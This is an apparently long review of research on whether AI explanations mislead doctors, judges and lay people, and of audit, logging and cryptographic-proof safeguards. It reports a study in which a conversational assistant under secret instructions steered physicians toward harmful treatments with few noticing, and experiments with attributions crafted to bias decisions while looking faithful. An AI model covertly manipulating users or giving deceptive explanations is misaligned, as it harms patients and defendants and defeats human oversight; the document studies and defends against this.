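The AI's recommendations changed the doses significantly, but adding an attribution made no substantial difference. The plain recommendation may already have moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go, or they may not have found the attributions convincing. The average rating for usefulness was about 2 out of 5, and several doctors commented that the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible.

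A doctor's rating of the explanations did not predict how closely that doctor followed the recommendations they accompanied. So a hospital that asks its doctors whether they find explanations useful will not learn whether the explanations influence them.

This experiment measured influence rather than harm, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients, and it did not include false attributions. Still, neither prescribing experiment found clear evidence that showing doctors a list of influential inputs changes what they prescribe beyond the effect of the recommendation itself, though both could have missed a modest effect.

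### Diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the same AI's diagnoses. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without the AI's answer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs and wrong about two. Some people saw only its answer and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a large language model (LLM) that can process images. Here is how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

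| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from the LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Most of the loss in performance came from the wrong answer itself, which lowered it by 14.6 points without any explanation. Compared with the wrong answer alone, adding the LLM's text lowered performance by another 6.5 points, while adding the heat map lowered it by only 0.7. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate the additional loss from the text at 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the effect may be quite small.

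The text made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Compared with showing only the AI's answer, adding the text raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to other systems, the text would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). Even then, it would make people less accurate in the cases the AI gets wrong, such as a missed melanoma.

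GPT-4V wrote each text to support an answer that a separate model had already given, so the text could not reliably show what that answer was based on. When the answer was wrong, the text rarely included a made-up symptom. More often, it presented an ambiguous feature as a sign of disease, such as a claim that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match. People without medical training could not easily tell that this was a weak reason. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and other instructions might have produced less persuasive text.

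#### Primary care physicians

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to look at photographs of many different skin conditions and type in up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's plain answer raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points and the LLM's text raised it by about 18, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

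When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. But their accuracy was only about 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. A physician who would have been wrong anyway can follow the AI to a different wrong answer, and measured accuracy stays the same. The result is therefore weak evidence for the resilience that Xu and colleagues infer, or for Columbia DBMI's description of the physicians' expertise as a "firewall".

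A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that experience helps, because the students were more likely to defer to the AI. However, the researchers counted someone as deferential if all of their correct answers came on cases that the AI also got right. A student who knows little dermatology can easily meet that definition without being influenced by the AI.

Physicians may also defer more when they read the LLM's text before making their own diagnosis. The deferential share was 19 percentage points higher among those who did so than among those who made their own diagnosis first. However, the 153 physicians were split across eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is only three or four physicians. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

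#### Radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) found that some written explanations can help experts. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

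Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the AI's short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the argument helped radiologists check the advice and catch errors.

However, the step-by-step advice was also more accurate. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it argued step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer, and 65% when it gave a list (counting only the first diagnosis). The radiologists with step-by-step arguments therefore had fewer errors to catch. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, still favoured the step-by-step format.

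The most relevant results are for cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis, depending on whether the explanation was medically correct:

| Format | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | No such cases | 30.4% |

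Radiologists were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it came with a long incorrect argument than with a short incorrect explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that errors in the diagnosis misled radiologists more than errors in the explanation did.

This table is based on few errors by GPT-4, which was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. The wrong cases also differed between formats, so the list may have looked so harmful partly because it failed on harder cases, where radiologists would have made the same mistake without it. The study measured whether an explanation was medically correct, not whether it reflected how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis.

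Other evidence from dermatology suggests that explanations designed for specialists can help them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports that explainable AI made melanoma diagnosis more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when it provided explanations. But more confidence is an improvement only when the diagnosis is right, and a misleading explanation might also increase confidence.

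### Deliberate steering in conversation

In all of these medical experiments, the AI gave its advice once and did not try to mislead anyone. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested an AI assistant that did try to mislead physicians. In their study, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in their own field, neurocritical care (intensive care for conditions such as brain injuries), and could discuss each case with the assistant.

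Every physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions. In one condition the model steered them towards the correct options, and in the other towards harmful ones. An expert panel had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Steering towards correct options | Steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were harmful | 2% | 49% |
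| Decisions that were correct | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected against the adversarial assistant. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

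These effects are very large, but Barrit and colleagues tested a conversational assistant, not feature attributions. The adversarial assistant could change its recommendations, the facts it emphasized and its replies to a doctor's doubts, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A SHAP chart can't do any of these things, so the 49% isn't evidence of how a manipulated list of top reasons affects prescribing.

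The comparison was also with an assistant that steered physicians towards the right answer, not with physicians working alone, so some of the 47-point gap may reflect mistakes that assistant prevented. But the result shows that giving a doctor the final decision is not enough to protect a patient from a persuasive system with a bad goal.

### Bail, reoffending and lay judgment

Several experiments on legal subjects come closer to testing a false explanation directly, though their participants were law students or members of the public.

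#### Trust in a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading description could make people trust a discriminatory model. They first asked 47 law students which inputs a bail model should and should not use. The students most often objected to race and gender and wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students wanted.

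They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified descriptions, without telling them which model was behind it. Each description agreed with the model on at least 97% of test cases. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail history and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
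|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Description with all four inputs | Included | Included | 10% |
| Description with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Description with only the inputs students wanted | Left out | Included | 88% |

The model was the same in every row, so the descriptions must have made the difference. The groups had only about 10 people each (9.1% is one person in 11), but a gap between 9.1% and 88% is still very unlikely to be chance. Most of the students trusted the misleading descriptions even though they had read a warning that the descriptions showed correlations, not causes.

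A description could match the model's decisions so closely without mentioning race because other inputs partly revealed a person's race. The same weakness makes fairwashing possible. An official who hears that a description is "98% accurate" can't tell from that figure whether the model uses race.

Because the students did not decide any bail cases, the experiment is more relevant to a court choosing a risk tool than to a judge reading one defendant's score. Six other students could ask for different descriptions, including ones that showed how the model treated people of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. That result is encouraging, but six people are far too few to rely on.

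#### Attributions designed to change decisions

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) provides the best evidence that false feature attributions can change decisions. In one of its four tasks, people read a defendant's profile, including race, age and criminal history, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction from an AI that was right 62% of the time, and a feature attribution for that prediction.

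The researchers made their misleading attributions in three steps:

1. They recorded how 80 people responded to the AI's predictions and attributions.
2. They trained a small neural network to predict those responses.
3. They searched for attributions that, according to this network, would push people to predict reoffending for Black defendants and no reoffending for white ones.

The search did not use the AI model. The attributions only had to favor, in total, the AI's actual prediction, so that nobody would notice a contradiction.

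New participants then judged 15 defendants each. The manipulated attributions were shown to 92 participants, SHAP to 89 and LIME to 71. The gap between Black and white defendants in how often participants wrongly predicted reoffending was significantly larger with the manipulated attributions than with SHAP or LIME. Everyone saw the same AI predictions for the same defendants, so the attributions must have caused the difference.

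The manipulation also made predictions about people's incomes significantly more unfair to women. It significantly increased unfairness in one kind of error when people judged whether a text was biased, but the evidence of an effect was weak when they judged whether a text was toxic.

Li and Yin report that people generally failed to notice anything wrong with the manipulated attributions, based on ratings that were as high for transparency and usefulness as those for the real ones. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each person saw only one kind of attribution, with nothing to compare it to, and a usefulness rating does not directly measure whether someone thinks an explanation is false.

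The researchers also used their method to design attributions to push participants towards answers that combined human and AI judgment, and this improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. Like the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, these attributions helped people without being faithful to the model.

The participants were online volunteers who earned $1.20 and a possible $1 bonus, whereas a judge would have more at stake and more time. No group saw the predictions without an attribution, so the experiment can't show whether the genuine SHAP and LIME attributions were better than none.

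#### Written explanations for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied written explanations for wrong answers. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, business, mathematics and law. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation from an LLM, and 30 of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their rating was based on.

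In about 65% of ratings, people said they relied mainly on the explanation. When they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (4.47 versus 5.76).

People trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in social sciences and law (3.92 against 5.04). The most convincing explanations for wrong answers tended to use a neutral tone and cite sources, statistics or equations, so they looked like expert writing. Flattering and emotional explanations were generally less convincing.

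Across all ratings in the study by Fan and colleagues, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. Trust was nearly identical only in the ratings that people based on the explanation, which is the result the researchers emphasize. Before the study began, they also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, which made the remaining ones more persuasive than typical LLM text.

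The experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the wrong explanations always came with wrong answers. It also measured trust, not decisions. Someone who rates their trust in an answer at 4.5 out of 7 might still check it before acting on it.

#### Judges, lawyers and jurors

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which judges, practising lawyers or mock jurors decide a case after seeing a false feature attribution. The mock-jury studies of malpractice varied what the AI found and how often it was wrong, but not its explanation. Other researchers have tested how risk scores affect judges' bail decisions and mock jurors' verdicts, also without varying the explanation.

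One study gave judges counterfactual explanations for a pretrial risk tool. Once the judges understood the explanations, they ignored them because they saw their role as deciding about the actual defendant, not an imaginary one. This suggests that judges may treat explanations differently than the public does, but it does not show how they would respond to a false list of top reasons. Such a list would be about the actual defendant, so judges could not dismiss it on the same grounds.

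A judge who follows a misleading score may also face little public pressure to examine it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered algorithms' decisions less fair than humans' decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and made the final decision. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed, not whether the reviewer caught errors.

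### Does expertise protect people?

The experiments give conflicting answers partly because they made different comparisons. The table shows which of them separated the explanation from the recommendation:

| Experiment | Participants | Same recommendation with and without an explanation | Genuine and false explanations of the same output | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Mostly psychiatrists | Yes | No | Choice of drug |
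| Nagendran and colleagues | Intensive-care doctors | Yes | No | Doses |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people, primary care physicians | Yes | No | Diagnoses |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Partly, because the advice also changed | No | Diagnoses |
| Barrit and colleagues | Physicians | No | No | Diagnoses and treatments |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Law students | No recommendation | Partly, with descriptions of a whole model | Trust |
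| Li and Yin | Online volunteers | No | Yes | Predictions about people and texts |
| Fan and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | No | No | Trust |

Only Li and Yin compared genuine and false attributions for the same recommendations and measured what people decided, and they did not recruit experts. No experiment on doctors therefore directly supports a patient's claim that a false SHAP list caused a bad prescription, or a hospital's claim that its doctors would have recognized the list as false.

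The evidence on expertise is more about wrong advice than false explanations. Wrong diagnoses barely changed the accuracy of the primary care physicians, but bad recommendations lowered accuracy from 0.357 to 0.299 in a group of mostly psychiatrists. In intensive care, doctors' years of experience had almost no relation to how closely they followed the AI. Neurocritical care physicians made harmful decisions about half the time when an assistant steered them, regardless of their experience.

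One plausible explanation is that expertise helps more when a doctor can compare a single piece of advice with her own opinion than when she forms that opinion in conversation with the system. Fan and colleagues' results fit this idea, since people who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the medical experiments also differed in their patients, their tasks and how misleading the AI's output was. To test this explanation, researchers would need to give similar doctors the same wrong recommendation, some as a plain statement and some in a conversation.

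### Does fluent text persuade more than a chart?

The direct evidence that text is more persuasive comes mainly from the experiment with 623 lay people. When the AI was wrong, the LLM's text harmed their decisions more than a heat map did. But this result may not apply to bar charts of SHAP values, and people without medical training may not have known how to interpret the heat map.

Among doctors, the evidence differs. The psychiatrists and other clinicians chose slightly better drugs when a bad recommendation came with written rules of thumb than with a list of features (0.327 against 0.262), although the researchers did not report the difference as significant. The radiologists were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when GPT-4 produced a long argument for it.

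The adversarial assistant led physicians to harmful decisions 49% of the time, while the attributions in intensive care added almost nothing. Because only the assistant was designed to cause harm, this difference does not show that conversation is more persuasive than a chart. None of these experiments made a fair comparison, which would give doctors the same wrong recommendation and the same false reason, once as a sentence and once as a bar in a chart.

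## What to require before an attribution may be relied on

No experiment has shown that doctors or judges can recognize a false attribution, so somebody has to check attributions before they reach them. A hospital can set conditions when it buys the software, a regulator when it authorizes the software, and a court when one side offers an attribution as evidence. Each should first ask whether anyone needs an attribution at all, because the later safeguards take time and money.

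### When a direct test is better

People often ask for an explanation when they want to know something else:

| What someone wants to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this drug better for this patient? | Clinical trials and the patient's record |
| Would the lender have accepted her if she were a man? | Running the model again with only her sex changed |
| Does the hiring model disadvantage women? | Comparing its decisions about men and women |
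| What were the lender's reasons? | An explanation, checked by running the model |
| Is something wrong with this model that nobody has thought of? | An attribution, as a clue to what to test |

Direct tests also take little computation. Rawal and colleagues report that by default SHAP runs a model 500 extra times to explain one case, and LIME 5,000 times. If an examiner runs 1,000 randomly chosen loan applications twice each, once as a man's and once as a woman's, the test takes 2,000 runs, less than half of what LIME uses for a single applicant. If no decision changes, the examiner can be 95% confident that changing the applicant's sex alone would change the decision in fewer than 0.3% of such applications. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing no change would be only 5% (0.997^1000).

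Bordt and colleagues stress that the examiner should design these tests and choose the data, because the provider has no interest in exposing its own model. They suggest standard fairness measures, such as comparing two groups' acceptance rates, either overall or only among people who deserved to be accepted. The second comparison is difficult for loans because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

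A direct test covers only what somebody thought to test. Changing an applicant's sex will not reveal that a model penalizes career breaks, although comparing men's and women's acceptance rates might. Changing one input can also create an impossible record, such as a pregnant man, and a provider could program its model to treat such records differently. Test cases should therefore look like real ones and be mixed in with them. A direct test also can't replace a legally required explanation, such as a lender's notice of its reasons.

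### Models that people can read

If people need an explanation, the provider may be able to use a model simple enough to read instead of a post hoc method. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining unreadable models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should design readable ones from the start.

An invented model for bail hearings predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three earlier arrests, and for anyone under 21 with at least two. A 23-year-old man with four earlier arrests and no steady job can see why it rates him as high risk, that it would have rated him as low risk with three arrests, and that his lack of a job made no difference. Explaining the rating this way doesn't require an explanation method or reference data, which someone could choose to get a convenient explanation.

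Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett apply this argument to criminal justice. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024), they use "glass box" to mean AI that people can understand. They want courts to presume in favour of it, and the government to justify using any AI that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot all fully understand. Their earlier article on forensic AI (Garrett and Rudin, 2023) also puts a substantial burden on the government to justify systems that people cannot understand.

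#### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Garrett and Rudin say the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, is a misconception. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025), they cite research showing that unreadable models do not outperform simpler ones in criminal law settings. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics*, which describes their work, goes further and says that unreadable AI performs worse there.

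However, *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) cites a credit-scoring study in which the best unreadable models earned 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points more per year than explainable ones. For a lender with $1 billion in loans, that would be $1.5 million to $2 million a year. A court might well think a lender should give up this income to use an explainable model. A hospital would find it harder to accept a less accurate sepsis alarm, because the additional errors would harm patients.

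Results from criminal records, which contain a few meaningful inputs, are also weak evidence about X-rays with thousands of pixels. Rudin gives examples from healthcare and computer vision, but a hospital can't assume that a readable model will perform as well as the one it wants to buy. It should ask the vendor to train a readable model on the same data and report how both perform on the same new patients. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)*, most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so this request alone could change what vendors offer.

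#### How a readable model can still mislead

Suppose the bail model also predicts rearrest for anyone who lives in a particular neighbourhood. If almost everyone there belongs to one racial group, the model can discriminate by race without using race as an input. Anyone can read the rule, but they would have to compare decisions by race to see its effect.

People can also mistake a readable rule, such as a formula that subtracts points for asthma, for a statement about causes. A provider can search through many equally accurate rule lists and pick the one that looks most innocent. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial context.

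Finally, only people who are allowed to see a model can read it. The ward's formula, 2 × lactate + 0.1 × age, would not help a doctor if the vendor kept it secret.

### Fixing the method before a dispute

If a provider uses post hoc attributions, it should commit to a method, settings and reference data before it explains any real case. This stops it from trying several options after a complaint and handing over the most convenient explanation.

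Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what to report with an attribution. They illustrate it with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default:

| What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|
| The model and the output being explained | A collection of decision trees; the probability of default |
| What counts as an input, and any changes made for display | 14 columns of the credit data |
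| Reference data | 1,000 records from the training data |
| How the method fills in missing inputs | With reference values, whatever the borrower's other inputs are |
| How it samples or calculates | An exact calculation for trees |
| Which mathematical guarantees it has | Attributions add up, among others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity checks | Passed |
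| A measure of faithfulness or stability | An "infidelity" of 0.012 |
| Known weaknesses | Income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated |

The sanity check replaces the numbers inside the model with random ones. The attributions should then change a lot, because an attribution that stays the same cannot be describing the model. Guided backpropagation, a method for drawing saliency maps, fails this check. Passing it proves only that an attribution depends on the model in some way. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entries for LIME or the most common versions of SHAP.

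The checklist's example shows why the recipient must read the answers critically. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the model's response to small random changes in the inputs. It is the average squared error, so the example's value of 0.012 means a typical error of about 0.11, its square root. If the output is a probability, the predictions are typically off by about 11 percentage points, which is a lot for a small change. The example also gives no sampling error, but if the provider drew the 1,000 reference records at random, another draw could give different attributions.

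Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal to researchers, not an established standard. For a dispute, the provider should also record who chose each setting and when. The recipient or an independent examiner should draw the reference data, so the provider cannot choose cases that hide discrimination. The provider should run the stability test with these settings before anyone relies on the list.

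#### What to log

For each decision, the provider should save:

- the exact version of the model and of the explanation software
- the person's record as the model received it, including any values that the software filled in
- the output, and the explanation as the user saw it
- the random seed and the reference data
- every run of the explanation software, including results that nobody used.

The provider can compute a cryptographic hash of each of these files, a short code that changes if the file changes, and give the hashes to an independent party on the day of the decision. An examiner can then use the hashes years later to check that nobody has altered the files. The hashes do not reveal what is in the files.

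The main burden is storing personal data securely for long enough. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months, but applicants have five years to sue. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but a patient might sue years after treatment. A provider should therefore keep logs for as long as someone could bring a claim, if privacy law allows.

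A method fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A provider can commit from the start to a comparison that makes the model look good, or build a model that hides how it makes decisions and then keep a perfect log of the harmless-looking explanations it produces. Checking for this requires access to the model.

### What an outside examiner needs to see

How much an examiner can establish depends on what the provider hands over:

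| The examiner has | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation | Whether the person's data are right and the attributions add up | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| Records of real cases and decisions | Whether outcomes differ between groups, and what the decisions correlate with | What the model would do if one input changed |
| The ability to run the model | Whether changing an input changes the decision | How the model behaves on cases that nobody tries |
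| The model's weights, code and training data | How the software computes explanations, and whether retraining changes them | Which of several reasonable explanations is the correct one |

People who have only their own explanations could pool them and look for contradictions, such as two applicants with the same data who were given different reasons. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that this puts the whole burden of proof on customers, who can rarely collect enough cases.

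The most useful further requirement is that an examiner be able to run the model rather than only read its explanations. The examiner doesn't need to see the code, because the provider can keep the model on its own computers and return a decision for each record the examiner submits. Bordt and colleagues caution that researchers still don't know exactly which legal questions an examiner can settle this way.

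With access to the code and training data, an examiner can run stronger tests, such as retraining the model with other settings. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even then the provider keeps considerable room to manipulate explanations through its choice of data, inputs and settings. This is more convincing than their earlier statement that such access rules out manipulated explanations, because an examiner who finds an unusual setting may be unable to show that it was unreasonable, and reviewing a system built by a large team takes a lot of skilled work.

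#### Trade secrets and court orders

Providers often object that access would expose their trade secrets. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* describes Levey and Hagemann's version of this objection. They also argue that transparency rules will not work for machine learning because the models are opaque. They have a point about source code, since an examiner learns very little from reading a neural network's weights, but the examiner can still test an opaque model by running it.

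Courts can also protect secrets without blocking an examination. In a US federal civil case, a judge can issue a protective order under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The order could let the loan applicant's expert run the lender's model but forbid the expert to copy it or discuss it outside the case. If the lender logged a hash of the model, the expert can check that the lender has supplied the version that made the decision.

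Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. This helps an applicant who can't afford an expert, although the judge may order both sides to share the fee. The judge should ask the expert to test the decisions directly, because only rerunning the lender's SHAP software may reproduce a misleading list.

These arrangements take time and money, so they work better for a lawsuit than for a routine complaint about a car loan. A protective order may also stop the applicant from seeing the evidence that decides her case.

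### Cryptographic proofs of an explanation

A lender with a secret model could explain a different model from the one it used, or rerun LIME until a convenient list appears. Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof, which combines two cryptographic tools to prevent both without revealing the model.

The first tool is a commitment, a code that the lender computes from its model's weights and publishes. The code does not reveal the weights, but the lender cannot later find different weights that match it. The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender prove a statement about the secret weights without revealing anything else about them. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

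ExpProof works like this:

1. The lender commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's general structure is public. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The applicant submits her record with a random number of her own. The software combines the two numbers to generate LIME's altered copies of her record, so the lender can't pick convenient ones.
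3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the model's output for every copy, the weight of each copy and the linear formula that LIME fitted.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published code.

Repeating all of LIME's calculations inside a proof would be slow, so ExpProof uses a shortcut for the linear formula. Fitting the formula means finding coefficients *w* that make a certain error *ℓ(w)* as small as possible. The lender supplies extra numbers, *u* and *v*, from which anyone can calculate a value *g(u,v)* that the smallest possible error cannot be below. The proof then shows that

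$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\le\ell(w)-g(u,v)\le\varepsilon$$

where *w** is the best possible set of coefficients and *ε* is a small tolerance. The lender's formula is therefore almost as good as the best one, and the software can confirm this without searching for the best one itself.

#### What the proofs cost

For ordinary LIME on neural networks, the lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof of no more than 13 kilobytes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest point where the decision changes needed almost 5 minutes.

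However, the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models had five or six decision trees. The proofs covered 300 altered copies, far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000. Rounding the networks' weights to suit the proof software lowered accuracy by about 1%. At 1.5 minutes per proof on the researchers' 64-processor server, a lender that proved 10,000 explanations a day would need about 11 such servers. It could save most of that cost by proving only the explanations that people dispute.

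#### Why a proven explanation can still mislead

The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the model it committed to. If the lender designed that model to discriminate while making LIME produce innocent-looking explanations, the proof will still confirm that LIME produced them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model.

*ZKBoost* (2026) presents such proofs for XGBoost, a kind of tree-based model. But *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) found that most research proves only that a model computed its outputs correctly, with much less work on training and data preparation. Even a proof of honest training may not be enough. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider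 who knows the test data can choose training data that make a model pass a cryptographic audit and then fail in use.

ExpProof also does not make LIME stable. If the applicant submits the same record with a new random number, she may get a different list with an equally valid proof. If the lender lets her submit her record several times, she could compare the lists to test the explanation's stability.

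It may be more useful to prove that the decisions themselves are stable. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves a secret model's prediction stays the same under every change to a record up to a stated size. A hospital could use it to show that a small error in a patient's record would not change her predicted risk, without disclosing weights that might reveal other patients' data. PANDA handled networks with more than 2.9 million weights, taking 5 minutes to produce a proof and 10 seconds to check it. Each proof covers only one record and changes to it up to the stated size, and it does not show that the prediction is right.

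Esposito and colleagues used proofs in a system for settling disputes about satellite images of forests. Human jurors review the software's decision using a heat map, and a proof shows that the software computed the map correctly. The researchers found that the system makes economic sense only if disputes are rare. The proof also does not help jurors interpret the map, which they still have to do.

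### How to display an attribution

A carefully checked attribution can still mislead if the screen presents it badly. For the 80-year-old ward patient, a poor display would say "High risk because of lactate and age". A better one would say:

> Her score is 16, and the ward average is 9. The attribution assigns 5 points of the difference to lactate and 2 to age. This does not show what is causing her illness or what treatment would help.

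A few rules would prevent the most common misreadings:

- **Name the comparison.** The reader needs to know that the list compares this patient with the ward, and that the order would be different for intensive-care patients.
- **Keep the signs and units.** If one input adds 9 points and another subtracts 8, a chart of relative importance might show 53% and 47%. The reader would not learn that they nearly cancel out.
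- **Show uncertainty.** If two inputs often swap places when the software runs again, the screen should show them as tied. If the whole order keeps changing, it should not show a ranking.
- **Avoid causal words.** "Because of", "due to" and "driven by" all suggest that the input caused the illness or the crime.

The screen should also show when reasonable methods disagree, but the provider first has to find out why. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same inputs, then comparing their reference data and their ways of filling in missing inputs, and then measuring each method's approximation error. They would call the disagreement substantive only if none of these differences accounts for it. This rule is sensible for researchers, but a doctor also needs to know about disagreements that come from the reference data, since she might otherwise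 assume the comparison she sees is the only possible one.

These additions take up space on a crowded screen, and a busy doctor may skip them. Warnings may not work even when people read them, as Lakkaraju and Bastani found with law students. A hospital should therefore test a display on its own doctors, using fictional patients and some deliberately wrong recommendations, and measure what the doctors prescribe rather than what they think of the display.

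### What regulators ask for now

Existing rules cover parts of this list:

| Rule | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support software | A description of the inputs, the method and its validation, and warnings about missing or unexpected data | Evidence that the displayed basis is faithful to the model |
| GDPR, as the EU's top court interprets it | An understandable account of the procedure "actually applied" | A set method for checking that account |
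| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as credit scoring | Logs, technical documentation and human oversight, with most of these duties starting in December 2027 | A test of the explanation itself |
| Regulation B | Specific reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered | Telling the applicant how the lender picked the main reasons |
| Revised draft of US evidence Rule 707 (not in force) | Attention to validation, reproducibility and the other side's access | A check that an explanation is faithful |

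None of these rules expressly requires a provider to commit to its reference data before a dispute, report how often the top reasons change, or measure how faithful an attribution is. None requires the provider to test whether a false attribution would mislead the software's users.

A hospital can write all these requirements into its contract with a vendor. A loan applicant or defendant has no such contract and depends on a regulator or judge to ask for the same things.

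## Two worked reviews: a prescribing recommendation and a contested risk score

Both cases in this section are invented, including the people, the tools and any numbers without a named source. In the first, a doctor wants to know whether she can cite a tool's explanation in a patient's notes. In the second, a defendant wants to show that an explanation left something out.

### A prescribing recommendation

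A 70-year-old woman being treated for bowel cancer comes to hospital with a urinary tract infection that has spread beyond her bladder. The laboratory will need about two days to identify the bacteria. Meanwhile, the hospital's software recommends meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic that works against many kinds of bacteria, including many that resist ordinary drugs. The screen lists "recent hospital stay" as the main reason.

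The tool estimates the chance, in per cent, that the infection resists the standard drug, ceftriaxone:

risk = 4 + 8 × (hospital stay in the past year) + 7 × (antibiotics in the past year) + 5 × (urinary catheter)

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three apply to this patient, so her risk is 24%. The tool recommends meropenem when the risk is 10% or more.

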